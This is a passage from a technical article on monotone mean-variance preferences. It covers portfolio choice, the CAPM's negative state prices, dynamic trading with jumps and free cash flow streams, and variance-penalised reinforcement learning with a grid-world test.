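Leaving out the best state lowers the mean, which on its own would reduce the holding. But it lowers the variance by even more, so the monotone investor holds more of the asset.

The optimal position can also be found without solving for κ and α together, using the link with capped quadratic utility that *On the computation of optimal monotone mean-variance portfolios via truncated quadratic utility* describes. In the version that Černý and colleagues give, one first finds the best position for an investor with capped quadratic utility u and no other wealth. In the example, this position is 1.515 and its expected utility is 0.00879. Dividing the position by 1 − 2θE[u] = 0.824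 gives 1.838 again.

### An asset that keeps improving

Maccheroni and colleagues raise the fifth return as far as 3. The table also gives each investor's wealth in that state.

| Return in state 5 | Mean-variance holding | Its wealth in state 5 | Monotone holding | Its wealth in state 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 2.083 | 1.10 | 2.083 | 1.10 |
| 1.10 | 1.357 | 1.14 | 1.838 | 1.18 |
| 1.15 | 0.917 | 1.14 | 1.838 | 1.28 |
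| 2 | 0.118 | 1.12 | 1.838 | 2.84 |
| 3 | 0.057 | 1.11 | 1.838 | 4.68 |

When the asset can triple in value, the mean-variance investor puts less than 6 cents of each dollar into it. As that return grows, the holding shrinks almost in proportion, so wealth approaches about $1.11 in the fifth state, which has a 10% probability, and $1 in the other states.

Both investors sell at first as the fifth return rises, because the portfolio stays within 1/θ of its mean, where the two scores are equal. Suppose the return rises from 1.05 to 1.055 while the holding stays at 2.083. An extra dollar in the asset now earns 5.5 cents in that state instead of 5, but the marginal value of money there drops from 0.17 to 0.07. The value of the extra dollar's return in the asset's best state roughly halves, so the investor gains by selling some of the asset. Maccheroni and colleagues describe this as giving up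 part of the windfall to be better protected elsewhere. At a return of 1.10, the monotone investor has 94.5 cents in the worst state, up from 93.8, and 8 cents more than before in the best one.

Investors who always want more money may also sell an asset as it improves. With exponential utility and θ = 10, the best holding falls from about 2.12 at a return of 1.05 to about 1.58 at a return of 3, which is less than the monotone investor holds. The mean-variance investor differs in that their holding keeps falling towards zero. The monotone investor's holding stops falling at 1.838, once the fifth state's weight is zero.

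At a return of 3, the monotone investor expects a profit of 37.7 cents per dollar and the mean-variance investor 1.2 cents. Yet the two portfolios differ by less than half a cent under V_θ, because any payoff above about $1.12 in the monotone portfolio, or $1.11 in the mean-variance portfolio, adds nothing to V_θ. Most of the extra profit is a by-product of a holding that the monotone investor chose for its results in the other four states.

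### Why the monotone position is never smaller

Let Y be the part of final wealth above the cap, (W − κ)⁺. This is the gift that V_θ allows the investor to make. The investor chooses the holding and the gift together, so the holding has to be the best one given the gift. For a fixed Y, the mean-variance score of R + α(X − R) − Y is a parabola in α, and its peak is at

α_mono = α_mv + Cov[Y, X]/Var[X]

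where α_mv is Markowitz's holding. The last term is a hedge. Money that the investor will give away when the asset does well offsets some of the portfolio's variance, which leaves room for a larger position.

If the investor owns the asset, the gift is larger when the asset's return is higher, so the covariance is positive or zero. If the investor has sold the asset short (borrowed and sold it), the gift is larger when the return is lower, so the covariance is negative or zero. The two investors are always on the same side of the market, because V_θ never exceeds the mean, so an investor who maximizes it would not accept a position with a negative expected profit. Maccheroni and colleagues prove the result for a finite number of states. With one risky asset, the monotone position is in the same direction as the mean-variance one and at least as large, and strictly larger if wealth ever exceeds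 the cap.

For example, when the top return is 1.10, wealth in the fifth state is 1.184 and the cap is 1.121, so the gift is 6.25 cents in that state and zero in the others. The gift's covariance with the return is 0.00053. Dividing this by the return's variance, 0.001105, gives 0.481, which is the difference between 1.838 and 1.357.

### Several risky assets

Maccheroni and colleagues add a second risky asset that does well when the first does badly. Its mean return is 0.998, slightly below the safe return, so it is useful only as a hedge.

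| State | Probability | Asset 1 | Asset 2 | Wealth, mean-variance | Wealth, monotone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.97 | 1.05 | 1.003 | 1.023 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.983 | 0.957 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 1.006 | 1.013 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.03 | 0.99 | 1.039 | 1.099 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 1.10 | 0.99 | 1.156 | 1.399 |

For each dollar of wealth, the mean-variance investor holds $1.66 of the first asset and $1.05 of the second. The monotone investor holds $4.30 and $3.04, and so borrows $6.34.

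An equal mix of the two assets returns 1.01, 0.995, 1.00, 1.01 and 1.045 in the five states. It falls below the safe return only in the second state, by half a cent per dollar invested. Without that small loss, an investor could borrow at the safe rate to buy the mix and have a chance of a gain with no risk of a loss. The monotone investor borrows heavily to take advantage of this and accepts a loss of 4.3% in the second state, where the mean-variance investor loses 1.7%.

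Both investors dislike a loss in the second state. They differ over the fifth state, where the mean-variance investor gives an extra dollar a marginal value of −0.33 and the monotone investor gives it zero. The prospect of a large gain there keeps the mean-variance investor from borrowing more. Maccheroni and colleagues instead say that this investor worries too much about the second state.

The comparison of positions does not hold for each asset separately. In an example with four equally likely states, one asset has excess returns over the safe rate of −1%, 2%, 0% and 10%, and another has excess returns of −1%, 0%, 2% and −1%. At θ = 10, the mean-variance investor holds 1.80 of the first asset and 2.69 of the second, while the monotone investor holds 2.50 of each. The gift falls entirely in the fourth state, where the second asset earns less than the safe rate, so a smaller holding of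 that asset is the better hedge.

The best portfolio may also not be unique. Černý and colleagues construct a market with four states and two assets in which either asset, or any mix of the two, gives an investor the same highest score. All these portfolios pay the same below the cap and differ only above it. Under mean-variance preferences, two portfolios with different payoffs cannot tie for the best score, because an equal mix of them would have a lower variance than the average of their variances.

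As in Markowitz's theory, monotone investors with the same beliefs all want the same mix of risky assets. V_θ responds to a change of scale as U_θ does, so an investor who is twice as averse to variance holds half as much of every risky asset. The monotone investors' mix can differ from the one mean-variance investors want. Here the first asset makes up 59% of the monotone investor's risky holdings and 61% of the mean-variance investor's. Monotone investors choose the mix with the highest monotone Sharpe ratio. A portfolio's monotone Sharpe ratio is the highest Sharpe ratio one can reach by giving away part of its gains.

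### Negative prices in the capital asset pricing model

If all investors hold the same mix of risky assets, that mix must be the whole market. The capital asset pricing model, or CAPM, starts from this observation. Let X_M be the return on the market and X_i the return on asset i. According to the model,

E[X_i] − R = β_i(E[X_M] − R), where β_i = Cov[X_i, X_M]/Var[X_M]

Beta, β_i, measures how strongly the asset moves with the market. Investors earn a higher expected return for holding assets that do badly when the market does, but not for bearing risks unrelated to the market.

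*Mean-Variance Theory in Complete Markets* (Dybvig and Ingersoll, 1982) showed that the mean-variance model can imply negative prices. Suppose each state has a ticket that pays one dollar if that state occurs and nothing otherwise. The ticket's price divided by the state's probability is the state-price density D. Any payoff is a bundle of these tickets, so its price is the mean of D times the payoff. One dollar invested in asset i grows to X_i, so E[DX_i] must equal 1 for every asset.

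One density that does this under the CAPM is

D = (1/R)[1 − λ(X_M − E[X_M])], with λ = (E[X_M] − R)/Var[X_M]

To check this density, we multiply it by X_i and take the mean, which gives (E[X_i] − λCov[X_i, X_M])/R = (E[X_i] − β_i(E[X_M] − R))/R. By the CAPM, the numerator is R, so the result is 1. A market is complete if investors can buy every possible payoff, including the ticket for each state. In a complete market only one density can price everything correctly, so it must be this one.

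D falls in a straight line as the market return rises, and it is negative whenever

X_M > E[X_M] + Var[X_M]/(E[X_M] − R)

This limit lies 1/S standard deviations above the mean, where S is the market's Sharpe ratio. Above the same limit, extra money lowers a Sharpe ratio. If the market's return can exceed the limit, tickets for the states where it does have negative prices, so someone who takes one receives money now and may also receive a dollar later.

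Such an opportunity is an arbitrage, a trade that can bring a gain and never a loss. In *Arbitrage, State Prices and Portfolio Theory*, Dybvig and Ross (2003) present the general theorem that three conditions are equivalent: there is no arbitrage, some set of positive state prices fits all the assets, and some agent who prefers more to less has a best portfolio. At CAPM prices, a single trader who wanted more money would take tickets without limit. Mean-variance investors do not take them, because extra money in those states would lower their scores.

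As an example, suppose the market consists of the risky asset whose best return is 1.10. Its limit is a return of about 1.089. The last column gives the density that monotone investors would produce.

| Market return | Probability | Density under the CAPM | Density under the monotone CAPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.1 | 1.61 | 1.76 |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 1.34 | 1.40 |
| 1.01 | 0.4 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| 1.03 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
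| 1.10 | 0.1 | −0.15 | 0 |

Under the CAPM, a ticket that pays $1 in the fifth and last state costs −1.5 cents. The negative price also lowers the value of assets that pay in both the last state and ordinary ones. For example, a call option to buy $100 of the market for $102 at the end of the period pays $1 in the fourth state and $8 in the fifth. The CAPM prices it at 3.6 cents and the monotone version at 13.2 cents.

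The argument requires complete markets. If investors can trade only the safe asset and the market itself, they cannot buy a claim that pays only in the last state, and there is no arbitrage because the market sometimes returns less than the safe asset. Dybvig and Ross make a similar point about jointly normal returns, where investors cannot buy the payoffs that cause the problem. Adding options on the market makes those payoffs available.

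### The monotone version of the model

Suppose instead that every investor uses V_θ and can buy any ticket. Let investor j have aversion θ_j, final wealth W_j and cap κ_j. At the best portfolio, the marginal value of money in each state matches what a dollar there costs, so

R D = θ_j(κ_j − W_j)⁺

In states where D is positive, one can divide by θ_j and add up over all investors. Total wealth then appears on the right, and the result is a density proportional to

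(k − X_M)⁺

for some limit k on the market return. The line from the CAPM becomes a line that stops at zero. The limit is not a matter of choice, since the density must price the market correctly, which requires E[(k − X_M)⁺(X_M − R)] = 0. In the numerical case, k is about 1.066.

Repeating the earlier algebra on the states up to k gives the monotone CAPM:

E[X_i − R | X_M ≤ k] = β_i^k E[X_M − R | X_M ≤ k]

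Here β_i^k is the covariance of the asset with the market divided by the variance of the market, both computed only over states where the market return is at most k. An asset's returns during exceptional booms therefore do not affect its price.

Maccheroni and colleagues (2009) claim that this model excludes arbitrage, unlike the ordinary CAPM, and leads to testable relations of the same form as the CAPM's. The relations are testable because researchers can use the formula to estimate k and then the conditional betas from past returns. However, the two models differ only in how they treat the market's very best periods, which are rare, so researchers would need a long record to tell them apart.

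The first claim depends on what counts as arbitrage. The monotone model never gives a ticket a negative price, so nobody is paid to accept a possible gain. But a ticket for any state with a market return of k or more costs nothing, and Dybvig and Ross define a free chance of a dollar as arbitrage. Ruling out arbitrage in their sense requires every state price to be strictly positive. In a complete market, the monotone model meets that stricter standard only if the market return always stays below k. Its density then equals the ordinary one, and the CAPM has no arbitrage either.

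In the market, the free tickets correspond to the tie between f and g. With the minimum-weight score V_θ,ζ, the density would be at least ζ/R, so every ticket would have a positive price.

### How large the difference is

For a normally distributed return, the formula for the two positions becomes very simple. The covariance of the gift with the return, divided by the variance, then equals the monotone holding times the probability that wealth exceeds the cap. Hence

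α_mono = α_mv/P(W ≤ κ)

The cap lies slightly less than 1/S standard deviations above the mean, so the asset's Sharpe ratio determines how often it matters.

| Sharpe ratio of the asset | Chance that wealth exceeds the cap | Monotone holding divided by Markowitz's | Monotone Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.7% | 1.007 | 0.400 |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 1.027 | 0.502 |
| 1 | 31.5% | 1.460 | 1.078 |

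A broad stock index could plausibly have an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.4. Someone investing in it for a year would buy less than 1% more under V_θ, an adjustment much smaller than the uncertainty about the index's expected return. The correction matters for investments with very high Sharpe ratios or a long upper tail. The five-state asset has such a tail when its best return is 1.10, although its Sharpe ratio is then only about 0.45.

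Černý and colleagues compare the two criteria in a one-year model with parameters broadly consistent with a well-performing stock. The highest squared Sharpe ratio is 1.7430 under mean-variance, and the squared monotone Sharpe ratio is 1.7482. The gap is small even at such high ratios because the investor trades continuously and can sell as gains mount. Only a sudden jump can push wealth above the bliss point, and the chance of finishing there is about 2.2%.

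Jarrow and Madan (1997), in *Is Mean-Variance Analysis Vacuous*, derive option prices for an economy in which the CAPM holds. They find that calls begin to have negative prices when the strike, the price at which the holder may buy, is two standard deviations out of the money, and they note that options this far out often trade. A calculation with normal returns gives a similar figure. If the market's Sharpe ratio is 0.37, single-state tickets have negative prices from 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, and calls have negative prices from a strike about 2 standard deviations above it. The call's price turns negative at a lower level because the call pays most in the states with the lowest density.

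Jarrow and Madan also fitted their model to prices of options on S&P 500 futures from January 1992 to September 1994. The model has three parameters: the market's mean return, its volatility and the length of the investors' planning horizon. The volatility estimates were stable, averaging 11%, and the horizon estimates averaged 0.95 years, but the data provided little information about the mean return. The average pricing error was 4.5%, compared with 3.74% for the standard Black–Scholes formula, whose only parameter is volatility.

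Jarrow and Madan take this as evidence that mean-variance analysis is vacuous in practice as well as in theory. But the gap is less than one percentage point, so the CAPM priced these options nearly as well as the standard formula did. The test also doesn't favour the monotone version, which Maccheroni and colleagues had not yet proposed. That model would price any call with a strike above k at zero, but buyers pay for such options.

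## Trading over time

In many standard markets, an investor who can trade repeatedly doesn't need the correction, because the strategy with the best mean-variance score also has the best monotone score. The investor sells risky assets as wealth rises, so wealth never gets far enough above the mean for extra money to lower the score. The best strategies under the two scores can differ if prices jump. To keep the formulas short, this section assumes that the safe asset pays no interest.

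### Complete markets

Suppose the market is complete, so an investor who starts with w₀ dollars can reach any payoff W that costs w₀. The cost of W is E[ZW], where Z is the state-price density. A sure dollar costs a dollar, so Z averages 1.

As in one period, the marginal value of money in each state matches the price of a dollar there at the best W:

1 − θ(W − E[W]) = Z

Solving for W gives

W = E[W] + (1 − Z)/θ

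Final wealth therefore never exceeds its mean by more than 1/θ if Z is never negative. In a complete market without arbitrage, Z is positive in every state, so the best mean-variance payoff belongs to G_θ.

It follows that U_θ and V_θ give this payoff the same score, but some other payoff might still have a higher V_θ. The worst-case formula for V_θ rules this out. Since Z is never negative and averages 1, it is one of the sets of weights that the pessimist may use. For any payoff W′ that costs w₀,

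V_θ(W′) ≤ E[ZW′] + Var[Z]/(2θ) = w₀ + Var[Z]/(2θ)

The mean-variance investor already reaches this limit. The mean of W is w₀ + Var[Z]/θ, and the variance penalty equals half of the gain over w₀.

The same argument applies to the strictly monotone score if Z is at least the minimum weight ζ in every state. If Z is below ζ in some states, the investor would buy payoffs in those states without limit. In a complete market, the strictly monotone investor therefore either follows the mean-variance strategy or has no optimal strategy.

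As an example, suppose a stock rises or falls by 10% in each of two periods, with a 60% chance of a rise each time. The investor has $100, and θ is 0.1.

| Path of the stock | Probability | Z | Final wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rises | 0.36 | 0.69 | 103.91 |
| One rise and one fall | 0.48 | 1.04 | 100.43 |
| Two falls | 0.16 | 1.56 | 95.23 |

Mean wealth is $100.85, and the best outcome is $3.06 above it, well within the limit of $10. The investor gets these results by holding $21.70 of the stock in the first period and, in the second, $17.36 after a rise or $26.04 after a fall. Any constant ζ up to 0.69 leaves this strategy unchanged.

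### Continuous prices

These holdings depend on how far wealth is below a target, which equals mean final wealth plus 1/θ ($110.85 in the example). The investor holds λ dollars of the stock for each dollar of shortfall, where λ is the mean return divided by the mean squared return. In the example, λ is 0.02/0.01 = 2, so the initial shortfall of $10.85 gives a holding of $21.70.

A return of r multiplies the gap between wealth and the target by 1 − λr. With λ = 2, a 10% rise closes a fifth of the gap, and a 10% fall widens it by a fifth. Wealth passes the target only if a single return exceeds 1/λ, or 50%.

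If prices move continuously, the investor can reduce the holding before any large move is complete. Each factor is then close to 1, so the gap can shrink but never close. This argument does not require a complete market. In more general models λ varies with market conditions, but wealth still cannot cross the target while prices are continuous.

Trybuła and Zawisza found in *Continuous-Time Portfolio Choice Under Monotone Mean-Variance Preferences* (2019) that the two optimal strategies coincide in an incomplete market where an untradable factor affects the assets. In 2020, Strub and Li extended the result to all markets with continuous prices. They did this by proving that the final wealth from either strategy belongs to G_θ, according to *Constrained Monotone Mean-Variance Problem* (Hu, Shi and Xu, 2023). Du and Strub showed in 2023 that the strategies still coincide when the investor faces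 trading constraints, such as a ban on short sales.

For a one-period normal return with a Sharpe ratio of 1, the monotone holding is 46% larger than the mean-variance holding. Continuous trading can remove a difference this large.

### When prices jump

In *Continuous-Time Monotone Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection in Jump-Diffusion Model*, Li, Liang and Pang (2022) study a stock whose price moves continuously except for jumps at random times. They prove that the mean-variance and monotone mean-variance strategies coincide if and only if no jump exceeds the variance of the stock's annual return divided by its mean annual excess return. For a stock with a mean excess return of 6% and a volatility of 20%, this threshold is 67%. A sudden rise of that size is very unlikely for a broad index, but less so for a small company awaiting the result of a drug trial.

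Only jumps in the investor's favour matter, because a loss moves wealth further below the target. This fits a finding by Li and colleagues that the two strategies coincide in a standard insurance model, even though claims arrive as sudden losses.

A two-period example shows what happens when wealth does pass the target. In the first period, the investor can buy an asset that loses 10% with probability 0.1, gains 10% with probability 0.8 and gains 40% with probability 0.1. In the second period, the investor can buy the stock from the previous example. Initial wealth is again $100 and θ is 0.1.

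| | Best under U_θ | Best under V_θ |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 120.19 | 129.30 |
| Holding in the first period | 88.82 | 227.86 |
| Wealth after a 40% gain | 135.53 | 191.15 |
| Second holding after a 10% loss | 58.14 | 104.17 |
| Second holding after a 10% gain | 22.61 | 13.02 |
| Second holding after a 40% gain | −30.68 | 0 |

After the 40% gain, the mean-variance investor is $15.34 above the target and sells the stock short to get back towards it. The stock has a positive expected return, so the investor expects to lose 61 cents on this position. The monotone investor stops trading after the same gain. This investor also starts with a much larger holding, because they don't treat the chance of a 40% gain as a risk.

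Li and colleagues find the same behaviour in continuous time. After a large enough jump, the mean-variance investor goes short, while the monotone investor sells everything and never buys again. A ban on short sales therefore changes the mean-variance strategy but not the monotone one. In their simulations, the monotone strategy produces final wealth with a higher mean and a thicker upper tail.

However, holding no stock is just one of the monotone investor's best choices. In the example, an investor with $191.15 could buy up to $618 of the stock and still be certain to finish at or above the target. V_θ does not increase with profit above the target, so the investor is indifferent between buying any amount up to $618 and buying none. Under a strictly monotone score, the extra profit would raise the score, so the investor would buy some of the stock.

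### Free cash flow streams

An investor who goes short to lower their wealth could instead withdraw money. The usual model forbids withdrawals during the investment period, but Cui, Li and colleagues (2012), in *Better than dynamic mean-variance*, allowed them and developed a new strategy. As *Time-Consistent Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection in Discrete and Continuous Time* (2012) explains, this strategy gives final wealth the same mean and variance as the best ordinary strategy, and the investor also receives a "free cash flow stream".

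The 40% gain in the example offers such an opportunity. The investor can withdraw $1.23 and buy $30.68 of the stock instead of selling that amount short.

| Choice after the 40% gain | Wealth if the stock rises (60%) | Wealth if it falls (40%) | Mean | Money withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell $30.68 short | 132.46 | 138.60 | 134.92 | 0 |
| Withdraw $1.23 and buy $30.68 | 137.37 | 131.23 | 134.92 | 1.23 |

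Both rows have the same mean. They also have the same variance, because the two outcomes are equally far apart in each row and have the same probabilities. The $1.23 is the difference between an expected gain of 61 cents on the stock and an expected loss of 61 cents.

Cui, Li and Shi apply the same rule to markets with jumps in *Better Than Pre-committed Optimal Mean-Variance Policy in a Jump Diffusion Market*. They point out that once wealth exceeds the target, continuing with the original plan means reducing both the variance and the mean of final wealth.

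Withdrawing money can also raise the score. If the investor withdraws the whole $15.34 above the target after the 40% gain and then stops trading, the score of the remaining wealth over the entire plan is 106.33, compared with a best score of 105.09 without withdrawals. The higher score does not include the withdrawn money.

Bäuerle and Grether showed in 2015 that such withdrawals are impossible in a complete market. One would expect this from the formula for W, since wealth stays below the target in every state. Černý objects that their definition of an allowed strategy is too broad. It includes doubling strategies, in which someone keeps raising a bet until it wins, and these create arbitrage even in the standard Black–Scholes model.

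Using a stricter definition, Černý shows that an investor can withdraw money without lowering the highest attainable Sharpe ratio if and only if the best mean-variance strategy has some chance of finishing above the target. In that case, the investor can also raise the ratio by withdrawing money, up to the highest monotone Sharpe ratio. To reach that limit, the investor may have to change the strategy as well as the withdrawals. In complete markets and in markets with continuous prices, any withdrawal lowers the highest attainable ratio.

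### Independent returns

Černý and colleagues solve the monotone problem for assets whose returns are independent over time. They replace V_θ with expected capped quadratic utility, which is easier to maximise in stages. At each moment, the investor chooses the λ that maximises expected capped utility for the next return alone. The investor then invests λ times the gap between current wealth and the bliss point, and nothing once wealth reaches that point. Multiplying these holdings by 1 + S², where S is the highest monotone Sharpe ratio from the whole sequence of trades, gives the best strategy for V_θ.

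The paper compares this rule to portfolio insurance, a strategy in which the amount at risk is proportional to how far wealth is above a floor. Under this rule, the amount depends on how far wealth is below a ceiling, so the investor takes less risk after gains and more after losses.

The solution also shows how the monotone Sharpe ratio builds up. If S₁, …, S_n are the highest monotone ratios available in n separate periods, the ratio S from trading in all of them satisfies

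1 + S² = (1 + S₁²)(1 + S₂²)…(1 + S_n²)

Ordinary Sharpe ratios follow the same formula, so the monotone strategy's small advantage in each period can grow over time. For the five-state asset whose best return is 1.10, the highest ordinary ratio in one period is 0.451 and the monotone ratio is 0.462. Over ten independent periods, they are 2.32 and 2.43.

In continuous time the products become exponentials. An example is the one-year stock model of Černý and colleagues, in which the two criteria gave almost the same result. The stock has a volatility of 20% apart from jumps, which arrive about once a year and whose log sizes are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10%. The squared Sharpe ratio builds up at a rate of 1.0091 a year, which compounds to e^1.0091 − 1 = 1.7430.

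For each dollar by which wealth falls short of the bliss point, the mean-variance investor holds $4.48 of the stock. Only a jump of more than 22% can take wealth past that point, and such jumps arrive about once in 45 years. If the investor keeps the same strategy but sets aside everything above the bliss point, the squared ratio rises to 1.7481. Switching to the best monotone strategy, which holds $4.51 per dollar of shortfall, raises it only to 1.7482. Almost all of the small improvement therefore comes from setting money aside rather than from trading differently.

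The difference can be much larger when upward jumps are extreme. In another example, large gains are so common that the expected return is infinite. Any holding then has infinite variance, so the mean-variance investor buys nothing. The monotone investor buys the stock and has a 41% chance of finishing at or above the bliss point.

Černý and colleagues also construct a market in which the ordinary Sharpe ratio has a finite limit but the monotone ratio does not. The investor can make infinitely many trades before the final date. Trade n loses 1/(3n³) or gains 1/(2n²), with almost equal chances, but it also gains 1 with probability 1/(4n²). This rare gain adds so much variance that the mean-variance investor makes little use of the later trades. The monotone investor can ignore the rare gain, and each late trade then nearly doubles 1 + S². By making enough of these trades, an investor can come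 as close as they like to a riskless gain.

### Plans that the investor wants to change

Trading over time creates another problem, which economists call time inconsistency and which the correction does not solve. A plan that was optimal at the start can stop being optimal later, even though the investor has learned nothing unexpected. In the example with two periods of 60% chances, the plan was to hold $17.36 of the stock after a rise and $26.04 after a fall. If the investor ignores the plan after the first period and maximises the score of final wealth again, the best holding is $20.83 in either case.

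The investor changes their mind because the variance penalty measures deviations from the mean expected at the start. After a rise the investor expects more, so the target increases from $110.85 to $112.59, while after a fall it drops to $108.25. An investor using V_θ changes their mind in the same way, because all of these payoffs belong to G_θ. Wang and colleagues note that strictly monotone scores are also time-inconsistent.

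Violating dominance is a separate fault from time inconsistency. Nothing in this example violates dominance, and the investor cannot withdraw money without losing efficiency. An investor can also be time-consistent and still waste money. In the example with the 40% gain, someone who maximises expected quadratic utility with a fixed bliss point of $120.19 makes the same trades as the mean-variance investor, including the short sale, but never wants to revise the plan. Černý therefore calls any link between free cash flow streams and time inconsistency accidental.

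The two problems look more alike under a weaker standard of consistency. Cui, Li and Li (2014), in *Mean-Variance Policy for Discrete-time Cone Constrained Markets*, require only that the rest of a plan remain efficient, meaning it is the best choice for some trade-off between mean and variance. In the market without the 40% gain, the plan passes this test. Holding $17.36 after a rise is best for someone with θ = 0.12, and holding $26.04 after a fall is best for someone with θ = 0.08. The short sale after a 40% gain fails because no one with a positive θ would sell short a stock they expect to rise. Cui, Li and Li find that whether plans pass depends only on the market, including any limits on what investors may hold.

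An investor can deal with time inconsistency by committing to the original plan, as in all the strategies so far. Basak and Chabakauri (2010) instead treat the problem as a game between the investor's present and future selves. At each date, the investor chooses the best holding given what they will choose later. In the two-period example, the investor will hold $20.83 in the second period whatever happens in the first, so $20.83 is also the best holding now. Following this plan raises the score 41.7 cents above the initial $100, compared with 42.5 cents for the committed plan.

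Under this approach, the two scores differ again, even when prices are continuous. If an asset's mean return and volatility are constant, the consistent mean-variance investor always holds the same dollar amount of it. Final wealth is then normally distributed, so it lies outside G_θ.

Wang and colleagues study consistent plans under the strictly monotone score. They calculate that a brief extra purchase adds to the variance penalty only in outcomes where final wealth stays below a cap. If the minimum weight ζ is zero, the consistent holding at each moment equals the mean-variance holding divided by the probability of finishing below the cap. For an asset with an annual Sharpe ratio of 1 and a year to go, the monotone investor holds about 28% more than the mean-variance investor. This gap closes as the final date approaches. With a Sharpe ratio of 0.4, the gap is less than 1% even with a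 full year to go.

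## Reinforcement learning with a variance penalty

In reinforcement learning, a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. *CVA Hedging by Risk-Averse Stochastic-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Daluiso, Pinciroli and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard setup. At each step the agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. A policy specifies how to act in each situation, and an episode is one run from start to finish. The agent normally looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. A designer who also wants steady results can subtract a penalty for the variance of either the total reward or the individual step rewards.

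### Penalising the total reward

The total reward of an episode is a prospect, so the mean-variance score violates monotonicity here too. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, warn that an agent that receives unexpectedly large rewards early on "may actively seek to incur losses" later to keep the variance small.

One of their examples, used to show that a good policy may need to remember past rewards, has two steps. The first gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, and in the second the agent can take or refuse another reward of 1. An agent that takes the second reward only after a 0 always ends with 1. An agent that always takes it ends with 1 or 2, which is never worse, but U_θ scores this policy at 1.5 − θ/8. If θ is above 4, this score is below 1, so the agent refuses the second reward after receiving a 1. Scoring the total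 with V_θ corrects this wrong ranking. At θ = 5, always taking the second reward scores 1.10 and refusing it after a 1 scores 1.

The penalty on the total is still in use. According to *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026), engineers in manufacturing prefer it because it has a single parameter and measures process variability, which they already care about. Mannor and Tsitsiklis mention a machine that deposits material on a surface, whose maker wants all the components to be alike. An unusually thick layer is then a defect rather than a gain, so it makes sense to penalise it.

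The penalty also makes the best policy hard to compute. Mannor and Tsitsiklis proved that maximizing mean reward under a limit on variance is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. The algorithm in *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (Xia and Yu, 2025) guesses the mean of the total reward, finds the best policy when penalties are measured from that guess, and then updates the guess. The agent has to track the reward it has collected so far. The algorithm always converges, but sometimes only to a local optimum.

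### Penalising each step's reward

Banks check their traders' profits every day, but a penalty on the variance of the yearly total does not capture swings within the year. Bisi, Sabbioni and colleagues (2019), in *Risk-Averse Trust Region Optimization for Reward-Volatility Reduction*, therefore proposed penalising reward volatility, the variance of single rewards across all steps and episodes. They proved that low volatility keeps the variance of the total low. A low variance of the total does not guarantee low volatility, since large daily gains and losses can cancel out.

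Reward volatility measures how far each step's reward is from one common average, so it penalises differences between steps even when nothing is uncertain. *An Alternative to Variance* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a maze with a safe route to a goal. Each ordinary step gives a reward of −1, and the goal gives 10 or 20. The volatility is 10 with the smaller goal reward and about 36.4 with the larger one, which fits a route of ten ordinary steps followed by the goal. The larger goal reward raises the average reward per step from 0 to 0.91. If θ is above about 0.07, the penalty rises by more than that, so doubling a guaranteed goal reward lowers the score.

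This can stop an agent from learning. Zhang, Liu and Whiteson (2021), in *Mean-Variance Policy Iteration for Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, alternate between two tasks. They calculate the average reward y of the current policy, then look for a better policy as if each reward r were worth

r − (θ/2)(r − y)²

apart from a constant. Any ordinary learning algorithm can do the second task. But an untrained agent rarely reaches the goal, so y is close to −1. At θ = 0.2, the prize of 20 then counts as −24.1 and an ordinary step as −1. Luo and colleagues found in their experiments that this change to the rewards kept the agent from reaching the goal.

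*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) has a similar example in which all rewards are certain but the best available reward differs between two situations. With a strong enough variance penalty, the agent rejects the policy that takes the best reward in each.

### A separate target for each step

Cacciamani, Daluiso and colleagues (2026), in *Time-inhomogeneous volatility aversion for financial applications of reinforcement learning*, argue that a sequence of rewards known in advance is not risky, however uneven it is. They give each step i its own target t_i and penalise only deviations from that target. With a penalty of (θ/2)(r_i − t_i)², the best target is the average reward at step i among the episodes that are still running. (They write β for θ/2.)

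They tested this quadratic version on a trader who must sell a million shares within five days. Selling quickly lowers the price, but selling slowly exposes the trader to market movements. Under the older volatility measure, even an extremely cautious trader never sells everything at once, because that would put most of the expected loss on the first day. With separate targets, the best plan ranges from equal daily sales for a trader who ignores risk to an immediate sale for an extremely cautious one.

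The quadratic version still punishes a reward for being far above its target. For a deviation x, the monotone version replaces the penalty with

ℓ(x) = (θ/2)x² for x up to 1/θ, and x − 1/(2θ) for any larger x

The threshold 1/θ is 1/(2β) in the paper's notation. Beyond it, each extra unit of reward adds one unit to the penalty, so the reward minus the penalty stays at t_i + 1/(2θ). Further gains are neither rewarded nor punished. This is the capped quadratic utility from before, with t_i as the sure part. If N is the number of steps in the episode and later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the score of a policy is

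sum over i of P(N ≥ i) × V_θ(r_i given N ≥ i)

Each step therefore gets its own monotone mean-variance score, weighted by the probability that the episode lasts that long.

The policy and the targets depend on each other, so Cacciamani and colleagues use a nested search. The outer search tries different lists of targets, with one target for each step, and keeps the list that gives the highest score. For each list, the inner search finds the policy that maximises the expected sum of r_i − ℓ(r_i − t_i), which is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with altered rewards. On a small enough problem, the inner search can find the exact solution by working backwards from the last step to find the best action in every situation.

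### The grid-world test

Cacciamani and colleagues tested the monotone version on a single problem, a small grid from Moldovan and Abbeel's *Risk Aversion in Markov Decision Processes via Near-Optimal Chernoff Bounds*. The agent can move in eight directions. It receives a reward of 35 for reaching the goal and −35 for entering a hazard, and either one ends the episode. Every other step gives a reward of −1, and an episode lasts at most 35 steps. With a probability of 8%, the agent makes a random move. Since the random move may be the one it chose, the agent moves as intended 93% of the time.

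The shortest route passes through a narrow gap between hazards and reaches the goal on the fourth move. An agent on this route has about a 75% chance of reaching the goal without slipping. The table shows the routes that agents with different penalties take when they don't slip.

| Aversion to risk | Quadratic penalty | Monotone penalty |
|---|---|---|
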